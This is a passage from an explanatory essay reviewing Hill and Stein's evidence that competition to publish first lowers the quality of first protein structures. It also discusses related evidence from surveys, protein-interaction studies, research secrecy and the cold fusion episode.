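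Hill and Stein measure a structure's potential by predicting how its paper would rank by citations in its first three years. They had more than 4,000 possible predictors, most of them traits of the protein. An ordinary regression with so many predictors would pick up coincidences, so they used LASSO, a method that discards predictors that improve the prediction too little. In their appendix, they report that a human protein ranks about 7 percentile points higher than an otherwise similar non-human protein, and that each earlier paper adds about 0.2 points. A protein of unknown function ranks 17 points lower.

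The prediction explains about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. Some of that comes from including the year of publication, so the proteins' traits explain somewhat less. The prediction is accurate enough to distinguish groups of proteins but not to judge individual ones. A structure at the 90th percentile of potential has a predicted citation rank of only 63 out of 100, and one at the 10th percentile has a predicted rank of 31. Scientists know far more about their proteins than the archive records, so the true differences in potential are probably wider.

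### Important proteins get worse first structures

Leaving out the structural genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimated

outcome = α + β × potential + an adjustment for the year of deposit + error

where potential is the predicted citation rank. Multiplying β by 32, the difference between ranks 63 and 31, gives the gap between high-potential and low-potential structures, meaning those at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

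About 6 percent of low-potential structures were in a race, and high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in one. Papers on the most promising proteins also had more authors, about 7.5 on average, compared with about 6.5 for papers on the least promising.

Teams took 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to deposit on low-potential structures, and about two and a half months less on high-potential ones. The high-potential structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the quality index. Their resolution and R-free were each about 0.64 standard deviations worse, and their Ramachandran outliers were about 0.35 standard deviations worse. The gap in resolution is roughly 0.3 ångströms, nearly as large as the gap between Irvine and Leiden.

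In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science*, Clancy finds some reason for optimism in how little time races save, since they seem to shorten projects from about 1.9 years to 1.7 rather than to half a year. But quality falls much more than project length when both are measured in standard deviations. Projects vary so much in length that the two and a half months saved is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, while quality falls by two thirds of one.

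One reason for the mismatch is that the recorded time starts with the X-ray measurement, whereas resolution depends on the crystal and the measurement. The months that teams save after collecting their data therefore can't make the data blurrier. If haste explains the poorer resolution, teams must also be spending less time growing crystals. Hill and Stein treat their results on time with caution for this reason. They add that a poor crystal may make the model slower to build, so teams would lose some of the time they saved earlier.

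Poor crystals could also explain much of the worsening in R-free. If the rule of thumb holds for blurrier structures, a resolution 0.3 ångströms worse raises the expected R-free by 0.03, slightly more than the observed gap. The loss of quality may therefore come mainly from teams settling for mediocre crystals, and much less from teams ending refinement early.

### Whether important proteins are harder to solve

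These results could arise without haste if important proteins were simply harder to solve. Large proteins tend to be harder to crystallise and model, so Hill and Stein adjusted for each structure's weight and its numbers of atoms and amino acids. Adding these measures of size tripled the share of the variation in quality that the regression explained, from 7 to 21 percent, but reduced the gap between high- and low-potential structures only from 0.67 to 0.61 standard deviations. When they sorted proteins into size bands, which avoids assuming a particular formula for the effect of size, the gap was 0.66.

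Some proteins are harder to work with than others of the same size, especially flexible ones. Hill and Stein argue that this matters less than it could, because crystallographers have found few rules for predicting which proteins will crystallise. Changing one amino acid can determine whether a protein forms neat crystals or none. If experts can't predict difficulty from a protein's known traits, a measure of potential based on those traits is unlikely to be closely related to difficulty.

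Another argument against difficulty as the explanation, made by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette in a 2021 review for Jotwell, is that harder proteins should take longer, but teams finished the promising ones sooner. This is a good argument for model building but a weaker one for crystal growth, because a team could struggle for years to grow a crystal before the period recorded in the archive begins.

Comparing first structures can mislead even after adjusting for size. Easy, important proteins don't stay unsolved for long. If dozens of papers discuss a protein and nobody has published its structure, several teams may have tried and failed, whereas an obscure protein may be unsolved only because nobody has tried. A blurred structure of an important protein is also still worth publishing, but a team with an equally blurred structure of an obscure enzyme may never deposit it. Either process would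 make the first structures of important proteins look worse, even if no team feared a rival.

Another explanation may be that careless researchers are drawn to promising proteins. Hill and Stein tested this by comparing structures by the same senior scientist, whom they took to be the last author listed. The gap in quality shrank to 0.49 standard deviations, so about a quarter of it may reflect who does the work, while the rest remains among structures by the same scientist. The gap in time shrank to about six weeks and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the same scientist works faster on promising proteins is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the resulting structures are worse.

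### Teams with less to gain from being first

Structural genomics groups help separate the effects of difficulty from those of competition. Since the early 2000s, they have tried to solve proteins with as many different shapes as possible, so that other researchers can use the structures as templates for related proteins. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health funded this work through the Protein Structure Initiative. Only 19 percent of the groups' structures in the sample led to a paper, compared with 83 percent of those from universities and companies, so the groups had less reason to fear being scooped.

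If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for every team. Hill and Stein therefore measured how quality changes with potential among structural genomics teams, and subtracted this from the change among other teams. The figures below are their estimates multiplied by the same 32 points of predicted rank.

| High-potential compared with low-potential structures | Universities and companies | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
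|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. Allowing only for sampling error, the difference could be between 0.3 and 0.5. The two kinds of team did almost equally good work on low-potential proteins, but on high-potential ones the work of universities and companies was about half a standard deviation worse.

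The time teams spent on proteins also supports the theory. Greater difficulty should slow every team down, but only the structural genomics groups spent longer on the more promising proteins, while the other teams spent less time on them.

However, the structural genomics groups were also much faster, taking an average of 0.6 years from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for the others. Their structures were still better, with an average resolution of 2.1 ångströms against 2.2 and half as many Ramachandran outliers. At first sight this suggests that speed does not harm quality.

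Hill and Stein attribute the difference in speed to university scientists usually waiting to deposit a structure until they have a draft paper, which structural genomics groups often never write. The structural genomics groups also worked on somewhat smaller proteins and had more people, listing about eight authors per structure compared with five for the university scientists. Because of these differences, overall speed is a poor guide to how carefully each side worked.

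But the explanation also weakens the evidence of haste. If the recorded time includes writing, a university team might finish a promising project sooner because it wrote that paper before its others. It might also put more people on the project. Neither would mean that the team took less care over the structure. The quality scores are therefore better evidence of harm than the dates are.

Quality also fell with potential in structural genomics, by 0.26 standard deviations, and Hill and Stein give two possible reasons. One is that the structural genomics groups publish some of their structures, so they may feel some pressure to be first. Competition could then explain the whole decline of 0.65 among the other teams. The other is that important proteins may be harder to work on in ways that size doesn't capture, in which case it is right to subtract the 0.26 from the 0.65. The groups spent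 extra time on promising proteins, which suggests some hidden difficulty. Hill and Stein prefer the smaller figure, after subtraction, and call it a likely lower bound on the effect of competition.

The estimate of 0.4 is a lower bound only if difficulty rises at least as steeply with potential in structural genomics as elsewhere, which may not be true. Read and Kleywegt suggest that structural genomics groups may apply stricter criteria before continuing with a project. Suppose such a group and a university team each grow a poor crystal of an important protein. The group moves on to another target, while the university team publishes a blurred structure because the protein matters. University structures would then look worse for important proteins, and part of the 0.4 would come from the groups' choice of projects.

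Structural genomics groups also faced pressure to produce many structures. Read and Kleywegt recall that in 2004 people worried this would lower the groups' standards. The pressure resembles the incentive in Heesen's model, where a scientist rushes even without a rival. It would affect obscure and important proteins about equally, so it should lower the average quality of the groups' structures without changing how quality varies with potential.

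### Known races and feared ones

A more direct test compares structures that were in a race with structures that were not. After adjusting for size, Hill and Stein found that racing teams took about five months less and produced structures that were almost as good, scoring 0.018 standard deviations lower on quality (standard error 0.028). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.04 standard deviations.

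Hill and Stein expected a weak result, because teams rush when they fear a rival, and whether one actually turns up is partly luck.

An example shows how much this can hide. Suppose half of all projects have a 9 percent chance of a race and the other half 6.5 percent, and that work in the riskier half is 0.4 standard deviations worse. The riskier half then accounts for about 58 percent of the projects with a race and 49 percent of those without one. The average quality of these two groups differs by only 0.035 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

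Suppose instead that teams could tell fairly well which projects had rivals, so that half of the projects had a 14 percent chance of a race and half had a 1 percent chance. Structures from races would then be 0.19 standard deviations worse than the others, a gap the data rule out. If haste lowers quality by this much, teams must be rushing mostly because they believe important proteins attract many competitors, rather than because they know of particular rivals.

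The five-month difference in time may partly reflect how the sample was selected. It includes only the first structure of each protein, so many of its racing teams are winners, and teams often win by finishing quickly. The selection could also hide some harm to quality if teams that happen to get good crystals finish earlier and produce better structures. But Hill and Stein's study of scooped teams found almost equal resolutions for winners and losers, so the selection probably hides little harm.

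### Using human proteins as a test

Hill and Stein used instrumental variables to get around the role of luck. This method requires a trait that makes a race more likely but affects quality only through competition. Any difference in quality between proteins with and without the trait must then come from competition. Dividing that difference by the difference in the chance of a race gives the effect of competition on quality.

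Hill and Stein chose human origin as the trait. Many species have similar proteins, but the human versions attract more interest because of their medical uses. They tried the five most common organisms in their sample, and only humans made a clear difference. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, teams finished them about two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.23 standard deviations lower in quality. Dividing 0.23 by 0.033 gives an effect of about 7 standard deviations.

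Taken literally, this means that a project certain to be in a race would be 7 standard deviations worse than one with no chance of a race. It would also be finished 5.2 years faster, although projects last only 1.75 years on average. Hill and Stein point out that competition varies far less than this in their data, so only the effect of a change of a few percentage points in the chance of a race is meaningful.

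The numbers may also be so large because observed races are a small part of the danger scientists perceive. In Hill and Stein's earlier survey, structural biologists put the chance of being scooped at 27 percent, while the rate estimated from the archive was 3 to 8 percent. If perceived danger rises three to nine times as fast as the number of observed races, being certain of a rival would lower the quality of a team's work by about 0.8 to 2 standard deviations, which is still large but possible.

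The more serious concern is that human proteins may be harder to solve for reasons unrelated to competition. Those in the sample were about 6 percent smaller than the others, which should make them slightly easier, but a small protein can still be very flexible and therefore hard to crystallise. The estimate would be too high if human proteins were harder to crystallise in some way that Hill and Stein couldn't measure.

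Hill and Stein also used potential itself in place of human origin, and got an effect of about 16 standard deviations. This adds little, because it is the change in quality with potential divided by the change in races with potential, and they had already reported both. It is also more than twice the estimate from human proteins. They suggest that the effect of competition may not be proportional to the chance of a race. Another possibility is that potential is linked to quality through something other than competition, such as difficulty. The method has to assume that there is no such link. The two estimates also aren't independent, since human origin is one of the traits used to predict potential.

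There is strong evidence that important proteins get worse first structures, but it is less certain how much of the gap comes from competition. The best available estimate is the 0.4 standard deviations from structural genomics, because it is an attempt to account for how hard the proteins are to solve. It could be too high if the structural genomics groups dropped difficult proteins, or too low if they also raced. Competition was not randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, which is partly why Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment.

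### Leading journals and poor structures

Crystallographers had suspected a related problem for years. In 2007, Brown and Ramaswamy scored the structures in the archive for quality and averaged the scores by journal. According to *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, they found that structures published in *Cell*, *Molecular Cell*, *Nature*, *EMBO Journal* and *Science* were, on average, significantly substandard.

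Brown and Ramaswamy suggested several reasons, including stronger competition for places in these journals and that reviewers for general journals may be less able to judge a structure. *‘All That Glitters Is Not Gold’* quotes a third reason, that such journals want results that matter to "science as a whole, not solely crystallography".

The structures in leading journals also tend to be larger and lower in resolution, because the projects are more ambitious. Brown and Ramaswamy allowed for this, but Read and Kleywegt think Brown and Ramaswamy's method did so badly, because it assumed that quality changes linearly with resolution. Four fifths of the structures that Read and Kleywegt examined had resolutions between 1.6 and 2.8 ångströms, so a line fitted to them mostly reflects that range. Outside it, quality falls faster than the line predicts. An ordinary model built from very low-resolution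 data then looks substandard, even if nobody could have done better with the same data.

Read and Kleywegt compared pairs of structures instead of fitting a straight line. They matched each structure from a high-impact journal with one published elsewhere that had nearly the same resolution, size and deposit date. Most of the quality gap disappeared, and they concluded that there was little evidence of systematically lower quality in high-impact journals.

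The two studies answer different questions, so this result need not contradict Hill and Stein. Matching structures by resolution is the right way to test whether a crystallographer made good use of the data. It can't detect the harm done by stopping too soon with a poor crystal, because it compares each structure only with others from equally poor data. If haste mainly affects the quality of crystals, as the dates and scores suggest, Read and Kleywegt would find little difference and Hill and Stein would find a large one.

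The gap between journals may also have closed since 2007. *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020) ranked 141,154 structures against others of similar resolution that were in the archive at the time, and found that the old link between a journal's prestige and poor structures seems to disappear over time. Better checks may have helped. By 2017, according to *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*, the publishers of *Nature* and several other journals required authors to submit the archive's quality report on a structure with their paper. Such a report can expose a careless model, but a team whose report is poor because of low resolution would have to grow a new crystal. Since Brzezinski and colleagues compared structures of similar resolution, their result doesn't show that teams had stopped settling for poor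 crystals.

Hill and Stein checked whether differences between journals could explain their findings. Among structures published in the same journal, the high-potential ones were still about 0.5 standard deviations worse, so differences in reviewers' expertise can't be the whole explanation. But this check is less convincing than it looks, because an editor may accept a blurred structure if the protein is important and insist on an excellent one if it isn't. Quality would then fall as potential rises within each journal, even if the two were unrelated in the field as a whole. The comparison across all journals doesn't have this problem, and the gap is larger there.

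### What the loss of quality means in use

A biologist who wants to know roughly how a protein works may need only its overall shape, but designing a drug to fit into a pocket on the protein's surface takes much more precision. Hill and Stein cite a suggestion from 2003 that a structure for drug design needs a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the first structures from universities and companies miss the resolution limit, and about 45 percent miss the R-free limit.

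The limits are close enough to typical resolutions that a modest loss of quality can make a difference. Suppose resolutions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.55 ångströms, averaging 2.05 for low-potential proteins and 2.35 for high-potential ones. About 21 percent of the low-potential structures and 39 percent of the high-potential ones would then miss the 2.5 limit. The comparison with structural genomics implies that competition accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 ångström difference. If so, about 26 percent of the high-potential structures would miss the limit without competition.

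To see whether drug developers need such precision, Hill and Stein used DrugBank, a database that links more than 11,000 drugs to the proteins they act on. Proteins with sharper structures had more drugs aimed at them, and the number dropped off near both limits. This fits the idea that blurred structures hold back drug design, but interest from drug developers could also lead to sharper structures. Hill and Stein used the best structure available for each protein, and a protein that interests drug companies is more likely to have been solved again, and better, after the first attempt.

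A poor first structure does the most harm until a later team replaces it, as eventually happens with many of them.

### After AlphaFold

Hill and Stein's data end in 2018, two years before the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold had made a big advance in predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Their estimates therefore describe a field in which teams usually needed experiments to determine a new protein's structure, and they can't show how much teams race now.

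In their model, good predictions could make races either less intense or more intense. If biologists can already learn most of what they want to know from a prediction, the first experimental structure is worth less, so fewer teams should try for it and those that do should have less reason to hurry. This effect would be strongest for single proteins whose shapes are easy to predict. Teams might then crowd into the remaining problems, such as how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it, and race there instead.

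Predictions could also speed up the experiments, since a predicted structure can replace the solved structure of a related protein in molecular replacement. Faster experiments give rivals less time to catch up, but they also let more teams compete. If every team gets the same prediction on the same day, they are more likely to start close together, and in Hill and Stein's model each month of delay then adds more to the risk of being scooped. Predictions don't improve the crystal, so a team that wants sharper data than its rivals still has to spend time growing a better one.

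## Evidence from other fields

Since real rivals can't be assigned to laboratories at random, an easy alternative is to assign imaginary ones. In May 2023 Hill and Stein emailed scientists a short survey that described two made-up projects, with randomly varied wording. Because each scientist received a version at random, differences in the answers can't come from harder proteins or less careful researchers, which are difficult to rule out in the archive's data.

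### Imaginary rivals

The replies included 309 from structural biologists who had published on structures in the Protein Data Bank. In the first scenario, a scientist has preliminary results and expects to publish them either in a leading journal, such as *Science* or *Nature*, or in a mid-ranking journal in the field. Respondents put the chance that another team was working on a very similar project at 72 percent if they read about the leading journal and 57 percent if they read about the mid-ranking one. Structural biologists therefore expect more competition on promising projects, as Hill and Stein's model predicts, but they think a competing team is more likely than not on ordinary projects too.

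In the second scenario, respondents imagined being fairly confident either that nobody else was working on their project (less than a 10 percent chance that someone was) or that another team was (more than a 90 percent chance). They used a slider to show how many months they would take to finish and submit a paper. They also said which of six checks they would do before submitting: replicating the key experiments, running additional ones, reviewing the code, reviewing the analysis, proofreading the manuscript and reviewing the literature.

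Respondents who expected a rival planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who did not. Hill and Stein scored respondents' answers about each check as 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no", then averaged the scores. The average was 3.4 percent lower among those who expected a rival. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in a hundred.

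Most of the fall came from a few of the checks. In their appendix, Hill and Stein report clear differences only for running additional experiments (*p* = 0.002) and for proofreading (*p* = 0.02). The proofreading result is weak evidence, because with six checks there is an 11 percent chance that at least one would reach 0.02 by luck. The result for additional experiments is more convincing, because Hill and Stein named that check as their preferred measure in *Competition and Quality in Science* (2023), the plan they registered before sending the survey, so they didn't choose it after seeing the results.

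### A third less time, almost as many checks

Oddly, scientists would cut their time by a third but their checks by only 3.4 percent. This may be because the answers were too coarse. A scientist who would spend a week reviewing the analysis and one who would spend an afternoon can both truthfully answer "yes".

The list also omits a choice that seems to matter most in crystallography, whether to spend another three months trying to grow a better crystal. The archive's data suggest that hurried teams settle for poor ones. The closest item on the list is probably running additional experiments. For this check and for replicating the key experiments, the fall was larger, between 5 and 10 percent.

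Scientists may also be more willing to admit that they would hurry than that they would skip a check. Hill and Stein acknowledge that respondents may have given the answers that sounded best. If scientists in both groups overstated how thorough they are, the survey would understate the harm.

But the small fall may be real. A 17-month project probably includes many weeks in which the team is busy with something else. A team that fears a rival can save months by putting its other projects aside, without skipping any work. The survey doesn't show whether teams saved time this way or by being careless.

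The proportional cut is more informative than the cut of six months, because respondents seem to have judged where to put the slider partly by how long it was. In a pilot, the slider stopped at 12 months and the comparison group averaged 8.4, or 70 percent of the maximum. In the main survey, it stopped at 24 months and the structural biologists with no likely rival averaged 17, or 71 percent. The pilot may, however, have reached different kinds of scientists.

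The two scenarios give a rough idea of how much faster a scientist would finish a promising project. Moving from a mid-ranking to a leading journal raised the expected chance of a rival by 15 percentage points. If a rise of about 90 points shortens a project by a third, a rise of 15 points shortens it by about 6 percent. In the archive, teams finished high-potential structures about 12 percent sooner than low-potential ones. The two figures are compatible, given that the archive comparison covers a wider range of projects. But by the same reasoning, the score for checks would fall by only about 0.6 percent, which seems too little to explain much of the gap in quality between important and obscure proteins. The survey therefore supports the direction of Hill and Stein's result more strongly than its size.

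### Nine more fields

Hill and Stein sent the survey to almost 100,000 researchers. Besides structural biologists, they surveyed scientists in cell biology, ecology, agronomy and horticulture, immunology, biochemistry, inorganic chemistry, condensed-matter physics, optics and social psychology. They received 8,237 usable responses.

Scientists in every field expected more competition for the more promising project, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. In every field, they also planned to finish sooner if they expected a rival. The average score for checks fell in 10 of the 11 groups that Hill and Stein compared, and the drop was statistically significant in nine. Two of the groups were overlapping samples of structural biologists, so the evidence covers ten fields.

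Structural biologists cut their time somewhat more than researchers in most fields, though about as much as cell biologists and immunologists, and they cut checks by a typical amount. They stood out in how much more competition they expected for a promising project. Hill and Stein infer that in other fields, rushing is less concentrated in the most important work. An optics researcher who fears a rival seems to react much as a crystallographer does, but has less reason to expect the most competition on the best projects.

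Only about 9 percent of the people Hill and Stein contacted replied. This matters less than in their 2019 survey, because here they compared randomly formed groups of respondents. The comparison is fair for respondents, but the effect could be smaller among people who didn't reply. Hill and Stein also chose fields whose papers often mention experiments, so the results may not hold for mathematics or other theoretical work.

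### Popular proteins

The survey records what scientists think they would do. Other researchers have measured how reliable published findings are on crowded topics, though they could not control how crowded the topics were.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, studied claims that one yeast protein interacts with another. They compared more than 60,000 such statements, which a text-mining program had found in titles and abstracts, with the results of automated experiments that had tested nearly all pairs of proteins at once. These experiments are probably less accurate than a careful small study, but their error rate is no higher for famous proteins than for obscure ones.

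Seventeen percent of the statements were confirmed by at least one automated experiment, compared with less than 1 percent expected by chance. The other 83 percent may still be right, because the automated methods can't detect some kinds of interaction. The 17 percent figure therefore matters less than whether the share falls as proteins become more popular, which Pfeiffer and Hoffmann judged by how often the literature mentions them.

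They distinguished two ways popularity could make the literature less reliable. Under pressure, scientists might adjust their data or tests until a result looks significant, which makes each statement less trustworthy. Or scientists might be as careful as ever, but with more of them testing the same false idea, one is more likely to get a positive result by accident. Suppose a test wrongly detects an interaction 5 percent of the time, and scientists publish only positive results. A false idea then has a 5 percent chance of appearing in print if one team tests it, and a 40 percent chance if ten teams do.

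Pfeiffer and Hoffmann measured the two effects with the equation

ln[*w* / (1 − *w*)] = *a* + *b* ln(*P*₁*P*₂)

where *w* is the chance that an automated experiment confirms the interaction, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the popularity of the two proteins. For individual statements, they estimated *b* at −0.020. For interactions that appeared at least once in the literature, however many times, they estimated it at −0.20.

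If both proteins become ten times as popular, the odds of confirmation fall by 9 percent for a single statement and by 60 percent for an interaction that somebody has reported. A 20 percent chance of confirmation would drop to 18.6 percent for the statement and to 9 percent for the interaction.

Many teams and selective reporting are alone enough to produce the larger effect, even if nobody hurries. It would disappear if the teams that found nothing also published. Haste could explain the smaller effect, but so could a scientist's wish for a significant result, even without time pressure. The smaller effect may also be an underestimate, because the odds for a single statement fell by 31 percent when Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used about 6,500 statements collected by expert curators instead of by a program.

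Popular proteins might also have more real interactions that automated experiments miss. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann note that some interactions occur only under special conditions, and biologists may find more of these in proteins they have studied for decades. Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg (2010), in *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*, found that for heavily studied yeast proteins, the evidence in the literature came less often from the yeast two-hybrid test, a standard test for whether two proteins bind, and more often from complex experiments such as measurements of biochemical activity. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used a two-hybrid test as one of their automated methods. They found the same decline with each method separately, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely, but the other methods might miss the same interactions.

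A protein's popularity is also only a rough guide to how many teams are racing to publish on it, since one laboratory could have written most of the papers over thirty years. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's study therefore gives good reason to treat claims on popular topics with more caution, but it is only weak evidence that rushing makes those claims less reliable.

### Independent teams

When many teams work on a topic, its findings can also become more reliable, if the teams check one another's work. In Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's data, automated experiments confirmed 8 percent of the interactions that appeared in the literature fewer than three times, but up to 40 percent of those that appeared more than 50 times.

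Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked more closely at who repeats claims. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the expression of a particular human gene, which is roughly how actively cells use it. They looked up each drug and gene in a huge automated experiment and counted a claim as replicated if the effect went in the same direction, which a random guess would get right about half the time.

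The following table shows how much more often claims replicated than chance would predict. It covers only drugs and genes for which the automated experiment gave consistent results across conditions.

| Support in the literature | Typical number of supporting papers | Replication above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 16% |
| High | 3 | 35% |
| Very high | 7 | 46% |

The figures are relative to chance, so claims with low support replicated about 60 percent of the time. Some of the improvement further down the table is due to selection, because true claims are easier to confirm. The first papers on claims that later gained high or very high support already replicated 72 percent of the time.

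Danchev and colleagues then measured how centralised the research was on each of 2,493 claims with more than one published finding. They called it centralised if a few scientists had contributed to most of the papers. The odds of replication were 64 percent lower for the most centralised claims than for the least. If the least centralised claims replicated 75 percent of the time, for example, the most centralised would replicate 52 percent of the time. They estimated that a claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

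Shared authors and shared methods probably both contribute. Two papers on the same claim agreed 99 percent of the time if they shared an author and 89 percent if they didn't. Scientists may be reluctant to contradict themselves, or may repeat the same mistake with the same equipment. Claims also replicated more often when the papers behind them used different methods and cited different earlier work. These differences largely disappeared once Danchev and colleagues controlled for centralisation and the amount of support, because communities that share authors also tend to share methods and reading.

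This evidence has little to do with speed. If anything, it counts in favour of races, since a race needs at least two independent teams and a centralised community has fewer of them. Danchev and colleagues also found that claims in more prominent journals replicated more often. We would expect the opposite if the fiercest competition produced the least reliable work and these journals published most of that work.

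But readers benefit from independent teams only when more than one of them publishes. In Danchev and colleagues' collection, 89 percent of the claims rested on a single paper. A race could make each team's paper a little worse while giving readers two papers to compare, so whether readers are better off depends on whether the losing team publishes. In structural biology it usually does, but a team in another field that reads a rival's paper halfway through its project may stop.

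### Keeping quiet

Competition can also make research worse by making scientists secretive. A colleague who never hears about an experiment can't warn that the samples may be contaminated, and a reader can't repeat a method that the paper leaves out. Secrecy may do this kind of harm even when a team doesn't rush.

*The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) describes discussions held in 2002 with 51 early- and mid-career scientists from major American research universities, divided into six groups. The researchers asked about work, ethics and careers, and never directly about competition, but the scientists kept bringing it up. Three researchers read the transcripts separately and then agreed on six harmful effects of competition, including less sharing of information and methods, sabotaging others' ability to use one's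 work, interference with peer review, and careless or questionable research.

One participant remembered a time when scientists gave away reagents freely, and said that people had since become more secretive, especially in a "hot field". People can remember the past as better than it was, and 51 people are too few to show how common a problem is. The participants were also talking about competition for grants, jobs and prestige, and priority is only part of that. The discussions are more useful for showing what kinds of harm to look for.

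Larger surveys have found similar results. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research by David Blumenthal and others, who found that life scientists who saw their fields as more competitive were more likely to withhold data or results. Some left information out of a manuscript to protect their lead. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), a survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, found that those in competitive fields also reported more behaviour that broke scientific norms.

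In *For Money or Glory*, Hong and Walsh (2008) asked whether scientists had become more secretive. They compared their 1998 survey of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists with answers Hagstrom had collected from the same fields in 1966. Half of the 1,042 scientists in the 1966 survey felt safe discussing their current research with everyone working on similar problems, compared with about a quarter of the 202 in the 1998 survey. Only 13 percent of the experimental biologists in the 1998 survey felt safe doing so.

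Hong and Walsh found that secrecy among scientists was most closely related to worry that somebody else would publish first. Many people blamed commerce for the secrecy, since American universities had begun to patent far more of their research after 1980, but the links with commerce were mixed. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, while those who collaborated with people in industry were less so. Patenting was associated with secrecy among mathematicians and physicists but not among experimental biologists.

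That link is partly built into the questions. A scientist who fears that a rival will publish first will also feel unsafe talking to rivals, so the two answers may express a single attitude. The decline in openness since 1966 doesn't have this weakness, but much else changed in those three decades, including the size of the scientific workforce.

Hong and Walsh also describe a possible case of deliberate misdirection. In the late 1980s, physicists were racing to find materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. Paul Chu submitted two papers in which a key formula contained Yb, the symbol for ytterbium, instead of Y, for yttrium. The wrong formula leaked before publication, although reviewers are supposed to keep manuscripts confidential, and Chu corrected it in the final proofs. Some scientists who had followed the leaked version accused him of trying to mislead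 them, but Chu said it was an honest mistake. Other physicists said they would have understood if he had done it on purpose, given what was at stake.

### A rushed announcement

The best-known example of a premature claim is cold fusion. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce. If they had been right, fusion might have provided cheap and almost limitless energy.

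Their rival, Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on a similar experiment, though he claimed a far smaller effect. The two groups had planned to send papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. The University of Utah wanted to secure priority, so it held its press conference the day before.

Fleischmann and Pons's first paper came out within weeks. It omitted a co-author's name and included radiation measurements that physicists soon challenged. It also lacked the obvious comparison with ordinary water, which should not have produced fusion. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. In November a panel convened by the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not convincing.

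The episode shows that fear of a rival can lead scientists to announce a result before they have done basic checks. It is less clear whether haste caused the error itself. Fleischmann and Pons kept working on cold fusion for years, with plenty of time and money, and still believed in it. If they had waited longer to announce, they would probably have written a better paper and might have spared other laboratories some wasted effort, but they might not have changed their minds.

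One case also cannot show how often races go wrong. People remember cold fusion because it failed so publicly, but when a hurried team is right, they tend to remember the discovery and forget the hurry. Watson and Crick were racing Pauling, and their structure of DNA was correct. Chu's superconductor was also real, whatever happened with the formula. To estimate the risk from cases like these, one would need a list of races compiled before anyone knew how they ended.

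Hill and Stein mention another case, the trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers received half doses by mistake. The mistake made scientists less confident in the results, and Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure was the likely cause. But most of that pressure may have had nothing to do with priority, because people were dying every day and the researchers had good reason to hurry even without competitors. The same problem affects any attempt to learn about races by comparing pandemic research with earlier work, since much of any drop in quality could come from the urgency of the disease rather than fear of being scooped.

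## Whether earlier results are worth the loss of quality

A hurried result can still be worth having if people need it soon. Hill and Stein accept that competition may lead scientists to work harder and disclose their results promptly. The drawbacks are weaker first results and the cost of repeating the work. Hill and Stein have estimated that cost in structural biology, but not the value of the benefits.

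### How much time extra teams save

A race can bring a result forward even if nobody hurries, because the first team is likely to finish sooner when more teams are working. Suppose each team is sure to solve a structure and is equally likely to finish at any moment in the next 12 months. The chance that none of *n* teams has finished after *t* months is (1 − *t*/12)^*n*. Adding up this chance over the year gives an average wait for the first result of 12/(*n* + 1) months.

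| Number of teams | Average wait for the first result | Time saved by the last team to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | – |
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 2 months | 12 days |
| 11 | 1 month | 3 days |

The eleventh team does as much work as the second but saves users only about three days. It may still want to join because it has a one in eleven chance of winning, but joining reduces the other ten teams' combined chance by almost as much. Hill and Stein mention this overcrowding as another drawback of competition but don't include it in their estimates.

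Extra teams are more useful when any of them might fail, but most of the benefit still comes from the first few. If each team has a 50 percent chance of ever solving the structure, a second team raises the chance that somebody will from 50 to 75 percent. An eleventh raises it only from 99.90 to 99.95 percent.

### Work that others can extend

Hurrying can save teams more time, but whether it does lasting harm depends on whether others can build on what they publish. Hill and Stein illustrate this with a survey of bird proteins. The ornithologist Charles Sibley began collecting eggs in 1958 to study the differences among species, and in 1960 he published a survey of more than 5,000 proteins from over 700 species. If he had feared a rival, he could have published a year earlier with 350 species, and somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Readers would have had half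 of the survey a year earlier and would not necessarily have waited longer for the rest.

This holds only if Sibley saved time by covering fewer species. If he had saved it by letting his samples become contaminated, somebody would have had to start again.

A crystallographer who wants to improve a hurried structure usually has to start again too. In Hill and Stein's example, a researcher can spend a year on a protein and reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, or six months and reach 3.0. If she chooses six months, another team that wants 2.5 ångströms must spend a year growing a new crystal, collecting new data and building a new model. Together they spend 18 months on a structure that she could have produced in 12.

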